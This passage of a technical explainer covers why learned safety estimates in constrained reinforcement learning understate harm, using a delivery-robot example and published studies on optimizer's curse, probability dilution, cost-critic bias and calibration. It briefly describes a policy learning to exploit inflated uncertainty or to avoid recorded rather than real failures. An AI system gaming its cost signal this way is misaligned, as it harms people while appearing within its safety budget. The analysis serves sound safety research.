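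Suppose ten routes are open to the robot, and each has a true expected harm of twice the budget. The designers estimate each route separately. Their errors are log-normal with a standard deviation of one doubling, so about two thirds of the estimates lie between half and twice the true value. A route looks acceptable if its estimate is at least one doubling too low, and for any given route this happens with probability 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten looks acceptable is

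1 − 0.841¹⁰ = 82%.

If every route causes twice the permitted harm, at least one of a hundred routes is practically certain to have an estimate within the budget. Among ten routes, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.69 times the budget, so the robot appears to be under budget while it causes twice the harm allowed. This happens even though the estimator doesn't tend to underestimate harm. Half of its estimates are too high, and the average estimate is 27% above the truth.

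This happens only if the ten errors are independent. If one faulty map shifts all ten estimates by the same factor, the chance of accepting an unsafe route stays at 16%, but all ten routes pass together, and comparing them can't reveal the problem.

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

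A year later, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction because a mistake in their simulation had produced wrong numbers for a related example. In the corrected results, the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. For a robot, choosing the option that looks best leads to the most disappointment when the options are nearly equal, because small errors then decide the choice.

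A harm budget works more like a threshold than a search for the highest value. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the matching effect, in which people systematically overvalue any uncertain option they choose because its estimate clears a threshold. Marks considers this the most general form of the curse, and it can occur without comparing options.

Suppose the true harm is half the budget on half of all routes and twice the budget on the rest, with the same errors as before. The designers accept every route whose estimated harm is within the budget.

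| Routes | Average estimated harm (budget = 1) | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Accepted routes | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The estimates overstate the harm by 27% over all routes, but on the accepted routes the true harm is 45% higher than estimated. A calibration test on all routes would not detect this underestimate. The average true harm on the accepted routes is still within the budget because many safe routes were available, but 16% of the accepted routes cause twice the permitted harm.

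Every reinforcement learning update makes this kind of selection, because it favours actions with a low estimated cost. The cost critic's own errors can have the same effect, because they also make the estimated cost of some actions too low.

One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of its group before choosing. Statisticians call this kind of analysis hierarchical Bayes. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did an overlapping article published the following year. In the ten-route example, suppose the designers know that the true harms centre on twice the budget and typically differ from that by a factor of about 1.4. An estimate of 0.69 times the budget then becomes about 1.6 times the budget, and the robot rejects the route. The correction depends on knowing roughly how large the errors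 are, and it can't remove an error that all the routes share.

### A robot with deliberately wrong uncertainty

Serfling and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's estimates of its own uncertainty are wrong. The robot drives 36 metres down a simulated corridor that is 6 metres wide and has no landmarks, so it gradually loses track of its position. Pedestrians walk along and across the corridor at about 1 metre per second and treat the robot like any other object. The densest of the three scenes is labelled c9p9, presumably for nine people crossing and nine passing.

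Twenty times a second, the robot's planner samples 400 candidate movements for the next two seconds, estimates their collision probabilities, penalises the risky ones and blends the rest into a command. The robot uses no trained policy, so the results don't include the effects of training. But a trained policy whose cost comes from the same kind of risk formula would be subject to the same errors.

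Serfling and colleagues changed two inputs to the formula. The *prediction spread* is the planner's uncertainty about where the pedestrians will go, and the *localisation spread* is its uncertainty about where the robot is. They set each either well above or well below its default and ran each combination at least 100 times. They then compared the predicted collision probability at each time step with what happened, using two scoring rules:

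- The *Brier score* is the average of (p̂ − C)², where C is 1 if there was a collision at that step and 0 if not.
- The *log loss* is the average of −ln p̂ over the steps with a collision and −ln(1 − p̂) over the rest, taken together.

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss, but the log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a collision happens after a prediction of 0.04%, the Brier score for that step is 0.999 and the log loss is 7.8. After a prediction of 1.59%, they are 0.968 and 4.1. For rare events, the log loss is therefore much better at exposing an estimator that gives danger a probability near zero.

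The table gives the results for the densest scene. The last column, calculated here from the observed collision rate, is the log loss of a forecast that always gives that rate.

| Prediction spread | Localisation spread | Success | Predicted risk | Observed collision rate | Log loss | Log loss of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.82% | 1.04 | 0.19 |
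| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The planner understated the risk in every setting, by a factor of 2.6 to about 130. When the prediction spread was small, its estimates were far worse than a constant forecast. They were clearly better than the constant forecast only when the prediction spread was large and the localisation spread was small.

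That combination also had the highest success rate, at 95.4%. When Serfling and colleagues also increased the localisation spread, success fell to 67.3%, the predicted risk halved and the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Adding uncertainty as a precaution would therefore have made the robot move less cautiously.

A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal area, whether or not it collides with people. A "collision" is any time step in which the centres of the robot and a person are less than 0.8 metres apart. The robot in the most successful setting took 57 seconds per run instead of 47. Multiplying time by collision rate gives about 2.3 seconds in collision per run in both settings, and at most 2.5 seconds in any of the four. The slower robot's lower collision rate therefore comes more from its longer runs than from fewer close encounters. In the comparison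 with other planners, Serfling and colleagues averaged these figures over successful runs only. If they did the same here, the table leaves out the worst runs.

The predicted risk may always be too low partly because, in the published formulas, the planner integrates over a square with sides of 0.8 metres, while the collision count uses a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, which has π times the area. If the software follows these formulas, and the predicted density hardly changes over that area, this alone would understate the risk about threefold. Correcting for it would raise the predicted 1.59% to about 5%, close to the observed 4.06%, but the predictions for the other three settings would still be too low.

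The paper also states its safety threshold inconsistently. One formula limits the collision probability to 5%, while another rejects a movement only if its collision probability exceeds 95%. Under the second formula, the planner would almost never reject a movement, and only the penalty on risk would discourage risky ones.

The same paper shows that a good result in one corridor is a poor guide to results in another. Trevisan and colleagues' planner succeeded in 98 of 100 runs in their own simulation but in about half of the runs in this densest scene. The planner does not account for uncertainty about the robot's own position.

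### How more uncertainty can lower the estimated risk

Serfling and colleagues blame *probability dilution* for the fall from 95.4% to 67.3%. A spread-out forecast places a little probability everywhere and not much in any one spot, including the spot where the robot is. If the predicted position of a pedestrian is exactly at the robot's centre, the estimated collision probability is

p̂ = 1 − exp(−R² / (2σ²)),

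where R is the distance at which the two collide and σ is the total spread. The variances of the separate uncertainties add up, so σ² is the prediction variance plus the localisation variance. The table uses R = 0.8 metres and compares a pedestrian whose predicted position is at the robot's centre with one whose predicted position is 2 metres away.

| Total spread σ | p̂, predicted at the centre | p̂, predicted 2 m away |
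|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 0.5% |
| 1 m | 27% | 5.0% |
| 2 m | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 m | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 8 m | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For the pedestrian 2 metres away, more uncertainty raises the estimated collision probability until the total spread reaches about 1.4 metres, then lowers it. For the pedestrian in the robot's path, more uncertainty always lowers the estimate. With a prediction spread of 1 metre, adding a localisation spread of 2 metres cuts the estimate for that pedestrian from 27% to 6.2%. Once the total spread exceeds 2.5 metres, a planner with a 5% limit stops reacting to any single pedestrian, even if the robot is driving straight at the predicted position.

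Serfling and colleagues multiplied the prediction variance by 1.2 in the settings with a large spread. If their planner applies this factor at each of its 40 steps, as their formula implies, a standard deviation of 0.22 metres grows to 1.4 metres after one second and 8.6 metres after two. The predicted risk to a person 2 metres away would peak after one second, and the forecast would be nearly useless after two.

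Dilution may not explain the whole fall in success. Enlarging the localisation spread reduced success even more when the prediction spread was small, from 87.7% to 47.3%, although the predicted risk was already below 0.1% and could hardly fall further. Shrinking both spreads also gave better results than the default settings, which succeeded in 78.0% of runs. Serfling and colleagues varied the localisation spread by changing the noise settings of the software that tracks the robot's position. Higher noise may have made the position estimate itself less accurate, which would make the robot perform worse even if its planner handled uncertainty perfectly.

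Satellite operators faced the same problem earlier. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains that uncertainty about two satellites' paths is often more than ten times their combined size. At a ratio of ten, the formula above gives at most a 0.5% chance of collision, so the analyst is always at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide.

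Lowering the alarm threshold catches more collisions, but even a low threshold misses them all when the uncertainty is large enough. One NASA team treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' size, 65% at twenty times, and none above about 34 times.

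They trace the problem to a general result, the *false confidence theorem*. It applies to any ordinary probability distribution describing what someone knows about a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the distance by which two satellites will miss. For any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a false statement about the quantity that will almost always be given at least that much probability. The proof draws a very small region around the true value. The statement "the value lies outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the probability because the region is so small. When tracking is poor, the range of miss distances that count as a collision is such a region. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also treats probability dilution as a special case of false confidence.

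The theorem is less damaging to a harm budget than to a satellite operator, who wants to know whether one particular pair of satellites will collide. A budget limits the average harm over many trips. If a pedestrian forecast has a spread of 8 metres and that matches its true error, people predicted to be in the robot's path will be there about 0.5% of the time, and the estimated harm is right on average. Better sensors would let the robot avoid those people, but poor sensors don't make the robot exceed the budget as long as it accounts for their errors correctly. A spread larger than the true error is dangerous because the person is usually close to the predicted position, but the robot drives there anyway and records a small risk.

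A trained policy could learn to exploit such an inflated spread. If the estimator reports too much uncertainty in corridors without landmarks, people there appear less likely to be hit, so the policy can drive faster for the same estimated harm. A planner in Serfling's simulation encounters dilution only where it happens to occur, but a policy that chooses its own route can learn to favor corridors where it occurs.

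Balch and colleagues recommend basing decisions directly on the size of the uncertainty. An operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with, say, 95% confidence, and manoeuvres if the regions overlap. Greater uncertainty therefore always leads to more caution. If a robot on a pavement applied a 95% region to each pedestrian, with a spread of 2 metres, it would have to stay 5.7 metres from the predicted position, which would block almost the entire width of a 6-metre corridor.

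## Bias in the learned estimate of future cost

A policy can exceed its harm budget even if every failure probability is right, because the cost critic can still get the total future cost wrong. The critic tends to underestimate this cost because training steers the policy towards actions whose future cost the critic has set too low, then uses those low estimates to train the critic further.

### How the critic learns

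Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An algorithm could wait for each trip to end and compare the estimate with the cost that followed. Most algorithms instead update the critic after single steps, using the target

c + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the target.

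Suppose the delivery robot speeds up towards a blind corner. Its budget is 100 serious injuries per million trips. In the same units, the step itself costs 1 and the critic estimates the future cost at the corner to be 60, so the target without discounting is 61. If the old estimate for speeding up was 21 and α is 0.1, the new one is 25. The danger beyond the corner affects this update only through the critic's own estimate of 60. If that is too low, the estimate for speeding up will be too low too.

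### Why random errors become understated cost

Suppose the robot can choose between three actions that all have a true future cost of 100. The critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120, independently of the others, so each estimate is right on average. The lowest of the three is 120 only if all three are too high, which happens one time in eight. On average it is

7/8 × 80 + 1/8 × 120 = 85.

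A policy that takes the action with the lowest estimate therefore appears to be 15 under budget when it has nothing to spare. In general,

E[lowest of (Q + error)] ≤ lowest Q,

provided that the errors average zero. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

The true costs need not be equal. In the next example, actions A, B and C have true costs of 100, 120 and 160, and each estimate is again 20 too low or 20 too high. C never has the lowest estimate.

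| Estimates | Chance | Action chosen | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80 | 1/2 | A | 80 | 100 |
| A 120, B 100 | 1/4 | B | 100 | 120 |
| A 120, B 140 | 1/4 | A | 120 | 100 |
| Average | | | 95 | 105 |

The noise makes the robot choose a worse action a quarter of the time and makes the chosen action look better than the best action really is.

This is the same selection effect as in the choice among routes, but a critic also passes the error back to earlier steps. In the example with three equal actions, the average of 85 becomes the target for the previous step. If the robot has three equal actions there too, with independent errors of 20 in either direction, the lowest estimate averages 70, although the true cost is still 100.

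Real algorithms usually change the policy gradually and weigh cost against reward, so they don't always pick the action with the lowest estimated cost. Training pushes the policy towards actions with low cost estimates only while the multiplier is above zero, which is most of the time for a policy that would exceed its budget without a penalty.

### Why it matters more than overstated reward

The same mechanism makes a reward critic's estimates too high, but Wu and colleagues explain that this does less harm because the policy depends only on how actions rank by reward. Adding 50 to every reward estimate leaves that ranking unchanged. Cost estimates must be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares them with a fixed budget. If the critic puts every cost 15 too low, a policy with a true cost of 110 has an estimated cost of 95. The multiplier then falls when it should rise,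 and the next policy is more dangerous.

This example assumes that the algorithm updates the multiplier from the critic's estimate. If it uses the measured cost of completed trips instead, an equal error for every action does no damage, because the multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost meets the budget. Unequal errors still do damage, because a critic that understates the cost of fast passes more than that of slow ones will keep pushing the policy towards fast passes.

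Wu and colleagues tested soft actor-critic with a multiplier, the combination that Li and Okhrin adapted for their simulated car. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes (complete simulated trips) and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic's estimate was far too low, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. The algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from stored steps, many of them taken by earlier policies. This makes the critic's errors larger because the current policy may choose actions that the stored data barely cover.

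### A memory of unsafe states

The bias also appears in algorithms that learn only from the current policy's trips. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined two of them, Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID multiplier. They averaged the current policy's discounted cost over 1,000 episodes and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost during training, across several simulated tasks.

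Their remedy adds an artificial cost to states that resemble past trouble:

1. Store the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost. A random projection compresses each state into fewer numbers and roughly preserves the distances between states.
2. Compare each new state with the ten most similar states in the memory. The added cost is u = √(K₁ + … + K₁₀), where K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).
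3. Train the critic on the target c + βu + γQ(s′, a′), where β is a correction factor.
4. Adjust β after each update, to max(0, γⁿ × (β − α × error / u)). The error is the critic's estimate minus the cost measured on recent trips, and n is the number of updates so far.
5. Keep each new policy close to the previous one, so that the stored states remain relevant.

The added cost falls quickly as the new state gets farther from the stored ones. If all ten stored states are identical to the new one, u is 3.16 before the algorithm rescales it. At a distance of 0.1, u is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. As an example of the correction, suppose β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and u = 0.8, and ignore γⁿ. Then β rises to 0.75 if the critic's estimate is 2 too low and falls to 0.25 if it is 2 too high.

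The factor γⁿ shrinks the added cost as the number of updates n grows. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the critic converges to the true cost, but it also means that the correction disappears even if the critic still underestimates that cost. The proof assumes a finite problem, a critic stored as a lookup table and infinitely many visits to every state and action. A neural network trained for a limited time meets none of these conditions.

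Gao and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit. The budget was 25 units of cost, and each result combines six training runs of 10 million steps. On the running tasks, they report no violations at any point in training and higher rewards than two earlier methods designed for zero violations. On the navigation tasks, they report significantly fewer violations, with rewards similar to or higher than those of the earlier methods. They present these results only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

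Two further comparisons suggest that the memory itself helps. Replacing the added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered rewards, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3, so a larger safety margin was not always safer. Training two separate critics and using the higher of their estimates reduced the understatement but didn't remove it. The critics' errors remain correlated, so both estimates are often too low at the same time.

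The method needs an accurate measurement of the policy's cost, both to set β and to show that the bias is gone. Cost is easy to measure accurately with a budget of 25 units per episode, but not for the delivery robot if its cost is a count of injuries, because most batches of trips contain none.

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget. It equals the limit for Constrained Policy Optimization minus the expected total of the added cost. The subtraction helps little when the budget is small, because no policy would qualify if the added cost totaled more than the budget. In the earlier delivery robot example, the older limit was about 141 times the budget, so the new one is at best about 140 times the budget.

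Underestimated cost may not be the only cause of violations. Feng (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, attributes them to maximizing task performance in every update. This keeps the policy at the edge of its cost limit, where any error in a cost measured from limited data can cause a violation. Feng's algorithm prioritizes the limit whenever a violation is likely, and it reduced violations by up to 99% with comparable task performance. The two explanations are compatible, since underestimating cost is most harmful when the policy is already at its limit.

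### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

An older approach makes the critic too high on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot's fall. Besides the usual error, their training objective contains a term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. For a critic stored as a table, each update then aims at

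target + w × (π / μ − 1),

where π is how often the policy takes the action in that state, μ is how often the data contain it, and w is a weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose fast passes make up 5% of the delivery robot's data but 20% of the new policy's choices. The estimated future cost of a fast pass rises by 3w, and that of a slow pass falls by 0.16w. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.47w. The increase depends on how unfamiliar an action is, not on how dangerous it is, so a new, safe detour would receive the same increase as a new, reckless one.

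The critic also screens actions before the robot takes them. If an action's estimated failure probability is above a threshold, the algorithm draws another from the policy, up to 100 times, and uses the one with the lowest estimate if none passes.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in navigation, pushing objects and walking. It cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with competitive task performance. They also proved an upper limit on the failure probability, and this limit falls as the deliberate overstatement grows. But quite a few failures still occurred when the permitted failure probability was zero, because the critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them and is therefore inaccurate early in training.

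### Adding a margin where critics disagree

Instead of penalising unfamiliar actions directly, an algorithm can train several critics and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It then uses

mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose four critics estimate a policy's cost at 70, 80, 90 and 120, against a budget of 100. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 18.7. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of 99 when k = 0.5, which is just within the budget, and 127 when k = 2, which exceeds it.

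Wu and colleagues used this rule in 2024. In their two example tasks, the learned estimate had severely understated the true cost, and setting k = 2 made it an approximate upper bound. However, the rule also rejects policies that are within the budget. Wu and colleagues argue that the margin need not stay large. Their full method adds a second penalty that steadies the policy near the limit, so new data accumulate around the actions it now takes. The critics' estimates for those actions then differ less, which reduces the standard deviation and lets the policy use more of its budget. With the second penalty, k = 0.5 was enough in the same tasks.

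Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, apply the rule to *offline* training, in which the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded trips. They use four critics and k = 2. Training improves only the reward when the raised estimate is well below the budget, reduces only the cost when it is well above, and does both in between.

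On four simulated running tasks, Guo and colleagues' policies used between 0% and 89% of the cost limit. None of the six older methods compared stayed within the limit on all four. One of these, which also raises cost estimates, met the limit on three tasks but earned almost no reward on one of them and negative reward on another. However, Guo and colleagues also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour and raise the critics' estimates in a separate training step, so their results don't show how much the margin contributes.

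Disagreement between critics reveals only the errors they don't share. In Wu and colleagues' version, all the critics have the same architecture, are trained on the same data and differ only in their starting values. If the data contain no children who run into the road, all four critics can estimate a cost of about 85 when the true cost is 200, and the margin is then close to zero.

### When every estimate goes up

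Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics often inflate or flatten estimated costs, which stalls learning. A policy improves by comparing the estimated costs of different actions. Suppose a critic raises the estimated failure probabilities of two actions from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.90 and 0.95. Both actions now look unsafe, and the small difference between them gives the policy only a weak signal to choose the safer one. A high multiplier makes this worse because it magnifies the inflated costs until they outweigh the reward.

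Their *uncertain safety critic* raises costs mainly where the critic is both unsure and predicting danger. For each stored step, they estimate how strongly the critic's parameters would respond to a small change in that step. A large response, v, means that the critic has little other data to rely on. The weight on the conservative term is

log(1 + v) × 2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, and log(1 + v) otherwise.

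A familiar, low-cost step with v = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.095, while an unfamiliar, high-cost step with v = 10 gets 4.8, about 50 times as much. The algorithm then pulls the estimates for the most uncertain steps towards the critic's more certain estimates for similar steps.

The table gives average reward and cost per episode for this critic, a plain one and a conservative one.

| Task | Cost limit | Plain: reward, cost | Conservative: reward, cost | Uncertain: reward, cost |
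|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The conservative critic led to higher costs than the plain one on four of the six tasks, which supports the objection. The uncertain critic had lower costs than the conservative one on five tasks and higher rewards on four. But its cost exceeded the limit on four tasks, including by 26% on CarButton2 and by a factor of two on HalfCheetah. The costs also vary widely around these averages. The headline reduction of about 40% in violations matches the comparison with an agent that has no safety critic, whose cost on CarButton2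 was 10.30.

Bethell and colleagues also measured the flattening directly by comparing how the estimated and true costs change from place to place on CarGoal2. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for their own critic. The conservative critic was still the best of the three at reproducing the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas, but its estimates were a poor guide to which way the policy should move.

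Other methods also limit the increase. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the increase only to steps that are unsafe or missing from the recorded data, and aims to bring their average cost up to a set threshold. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) have several critics predict a range of possible future costs instead of one average, then pool the predictions and discard the lowest. If ten predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 and 200, discarding two zeros raises the average from 40 to 50. Li and colleagues report competitive safety on speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks, but acknowledge that their control over the cost of exploration fails while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

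Their approach suits frequent costs better than rare injuries. A critic that predicts 25 evenly spaced percentiles of the cost goes no higher than the 98th. If the cost is the number of injuries and one trip in 10,000 causes one, the correct value for all 25 is zero, and their average is still zero after some are discarded.

### A wrong cost signal

These methods correct the critic's sum but take the cost of each step as given. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use noise-free costs and that real costs may be noisy. They suggest storing a state in the memory when its expected total cost is high, rather than because of a single reading, so that random errors average out. This doesn't help if the readings are too low on average.

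If the risk model underestimates every collision probability, even a perfect critic underestimates the harm. The average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes still matches the critic's prediction, because it is calculated from the same underestimated costs. A memory of unsafe states can also miss dangerous moments. For example, Li and Okhrin's overlap test assigns no cost to many near misses, so those states may never enter the memory.

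A critic designed to overestimate cost might happen to offset some of the understatement, but the designer can't count on it. The margin in Wu and colleagues' method depends on how much the critics' estimates differ, and they differ less with more data. Four well-trained critics would therefore produce nearly the same understated estimate of harm, and the margin would almost disappear.

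## Checking and correcting failure probabilities with data

Designers can detect an understated collision probability only by comparing predictions with real outcomes or with results from tests more realistic than the training simulator. The scarcity of injury data limits every method below, even though data on ordinary driving are plentiful.

### Good scores that hide rare dangers

A reliability table, which compares predicted and observed frequencies group by group, works only for groups with enough collisions. If an estimator gives 100,000 passes a collision probability of 0.1% each, about 100 collisions should follow, and the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. If it gives 10,000 passes a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the group should contain 0.1 collisions on average. The chance of seeing none is 90% if the estimate is right and 74% if the true probability is three times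 higher, so seeing none is almost no help in telling the two cases apart.

The Brier score and the log loss each reduce the comparison to one number, but ordinary passes dominate both. In a hypothetical test of 1,000,000 passes, 1,000 take place at a school gate, where the true collision probability is 2%, and the rest take place where it is 1 in 10,000. One estimator assigns each pass its true probability, while another assigns every pass the overall average, about 1.2 in 10,000.

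| Expected result | Knows both figures | Always gives the average |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0001195 | 0.0001199 |
| Log loss | 0.00112 | 0.00120 |
| Predicted collisions at the gate | 20 | 0.12 |

The Brier scores differ by 0.3% and the log losses by 7.5%, although the second estimator understates the danger at the gate by a factor of 167. Neither score accounts for severity, so a collision that breaks a child's leg counts the same as one that bruises an adult. A better check for a harm budget is to add up p̂ × h separately for schools, crossings and other situations chosen in advance, then compare each total with the injuries that occurred there.

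In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found a similar problem with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. A classifier that saw only colour images judged whether the wax was overheating with 87.0% accuracy. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe cases and on unsafe ones, was only 62.6%, and guessing would give 50%. With infrared images, accuracy was 96.9% and balanced accuracy was 98.3%. The evaluation used about four recorded trajectories, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two measures for colour images is large.

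### How many trials a small probability needs

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most some limit L, a designer needs (1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes about 3/L trials without a failure. If any trial fails, the designer needs more trials to show the same limit.

| Limit on p | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
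|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 | 6,300,000 |

A machine whose true failure probability exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the failure-free test. But a machine that meets the limit can easily fail it. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the true probability is half that, 3,000 trials have a 78% chance of including at least one failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 26%.

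Checking the delivery robot's budget of one serious injury per 10,000 trips would take 100 robots a month, at ten trips each per day. Checking a budget of one per 10 million trips would take the same fleet 82 years. If the policy changes substantially, the count has to start again, because the old trips don't test the new policy's choices. The trials also need to resemble the robot's future work, because 30,000 trips along one sunny street are weak evidence of its safety on a wet winter evening.

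Counting near misses instead of injuries gives more data. But the designer then has to assume how many near misses occur for each injury, and that ratio can change when the robot drives differently.

### Making failures more common in tests

Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives them less weight in the estimate. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a child runs out in 1 of 10,000 passes and the robot hits 1 in 100 of these children, or one per million passes. An ordinary simulation needs about 100 million passes to produce 100 collisions, which gives a relative error of 10%. If a child runs out in every simulated pass, 10,000 passes are enough.

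Designers still have to check the assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000. Estimating it to within 10% takes about a million real passes, but a camera on a lamp post can record how often children run out, so no robot has to endanger them. The simulator must also reproduce how children move and how the robot's sensors respond.

A test that contains only running children misses every other kind of accident. If the robot also hits one cyclist per 300,000 passes, the true rate is 4.3 collisions per million passes, but the test measures only the one per million that involves children. Designers can mix in ordinary traffic to give every real situation some chance of appearing. They then need to check the weights, because if a situation is 100 times rarer in the test than on the street, a single collision in it counts as 100, and one chance event can dominate the estimate.

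A deliberate search for failures needs even fewer trials. A program varies the child's starting point, the child's speed and the glare of the sun, and keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to a collision. It may find a crash within a few hundred runs. Engineers can then fix the weakness that the crash revealed, but they can't calculate a failure probability from it, because nobody yet knows how often that combination of conditions occurs. A search that finds no crash is weak evidence of safety, since the program may have focused on one kind of accident and missed another.

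### Recalibration and the loop it creates

Recalibration corrects an estimator by replacing each prediction with the frequency that usually followed it. The designer sets aside some trips that the estimator hasn't trained on and fits a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies. If events with a prediction of 1% happened 2.1% of the time, the curve turns 1% into 2.1%. One common curve has only two parameters, a and b, where p′ is the corrected probability:

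ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)).

With b = 1 and a = ln 3, the correction roughly triples every small probability. The designer then recalculates the costs and retrains the policy, because the old policy used its budget according to the wrong probabilities.

Retraining changes which situations the robot enters, and the curve may not fit the new ones. In this example, every collision is equally severe, so the budget can be a number of collisions, set at two per 1,000 trips. On each trip the robot has one chance to squeeze past a person beside a parked van, which saves two minutes, and two chances to pass someone on open pavement, which save one minute each. Each time, it can wait instead, at no risk. The true collision probability is 1% beside the van and 0.1% in the open, but the estimator gives 0.1% for both.

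The data came from a cautious policy that made only 5% of its passes beside vans. Collisions followed 0.145% of its passes, so the curve raises every estimate of 0.1% to 0.145%. The table shows what happens if the designer repeatedly retrains the policy, collects new data and refits the curve.

| Policy | Probability charged per pass | Passes beside vans per trip | Open passes per trip | True collisions per 1,000 trips | Minutes saved per trip |
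|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 0.145% | 1 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Second retraining | 0.75% | 0.27 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Third retraining | 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Best policy with true probabilities | 1% or 0.1% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first retrained policy favors passes near vans because they save more time for the same estimated risk, and it causes five times the permitted number of collisions. By the third round, the estimate is calibrated for the passes the robot makes, and the robot stays within its collision limit. But it has given up the safe passes because the estimator overstates their risk tenfold, so it saves a fifth of the time it could. More data of the same kind won't change this. The designer has to notice that vans affect the risk and fit separate curves for vans and open pavement.

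Smaller policy changes between rounds would reduce the first overshoot but require more rounds, each with its own data. Measuring the third policy's collision rate to within 10% takes about 100 collisions, or 50,000 trips. On a real pavement those collisions would be with people, so designers usually rely on simulators, recorded traffic or near misses, each of which can introduce its own errors.

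A policy may also learn to avoid recorded failures instead of real ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving on a hot plate, where the vehicle looked burnt in camera images only after it had left the plate. The safety controller trained on those images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without the camera showing it. Recalibrating against the camera images wouldn't have revealed the problem.

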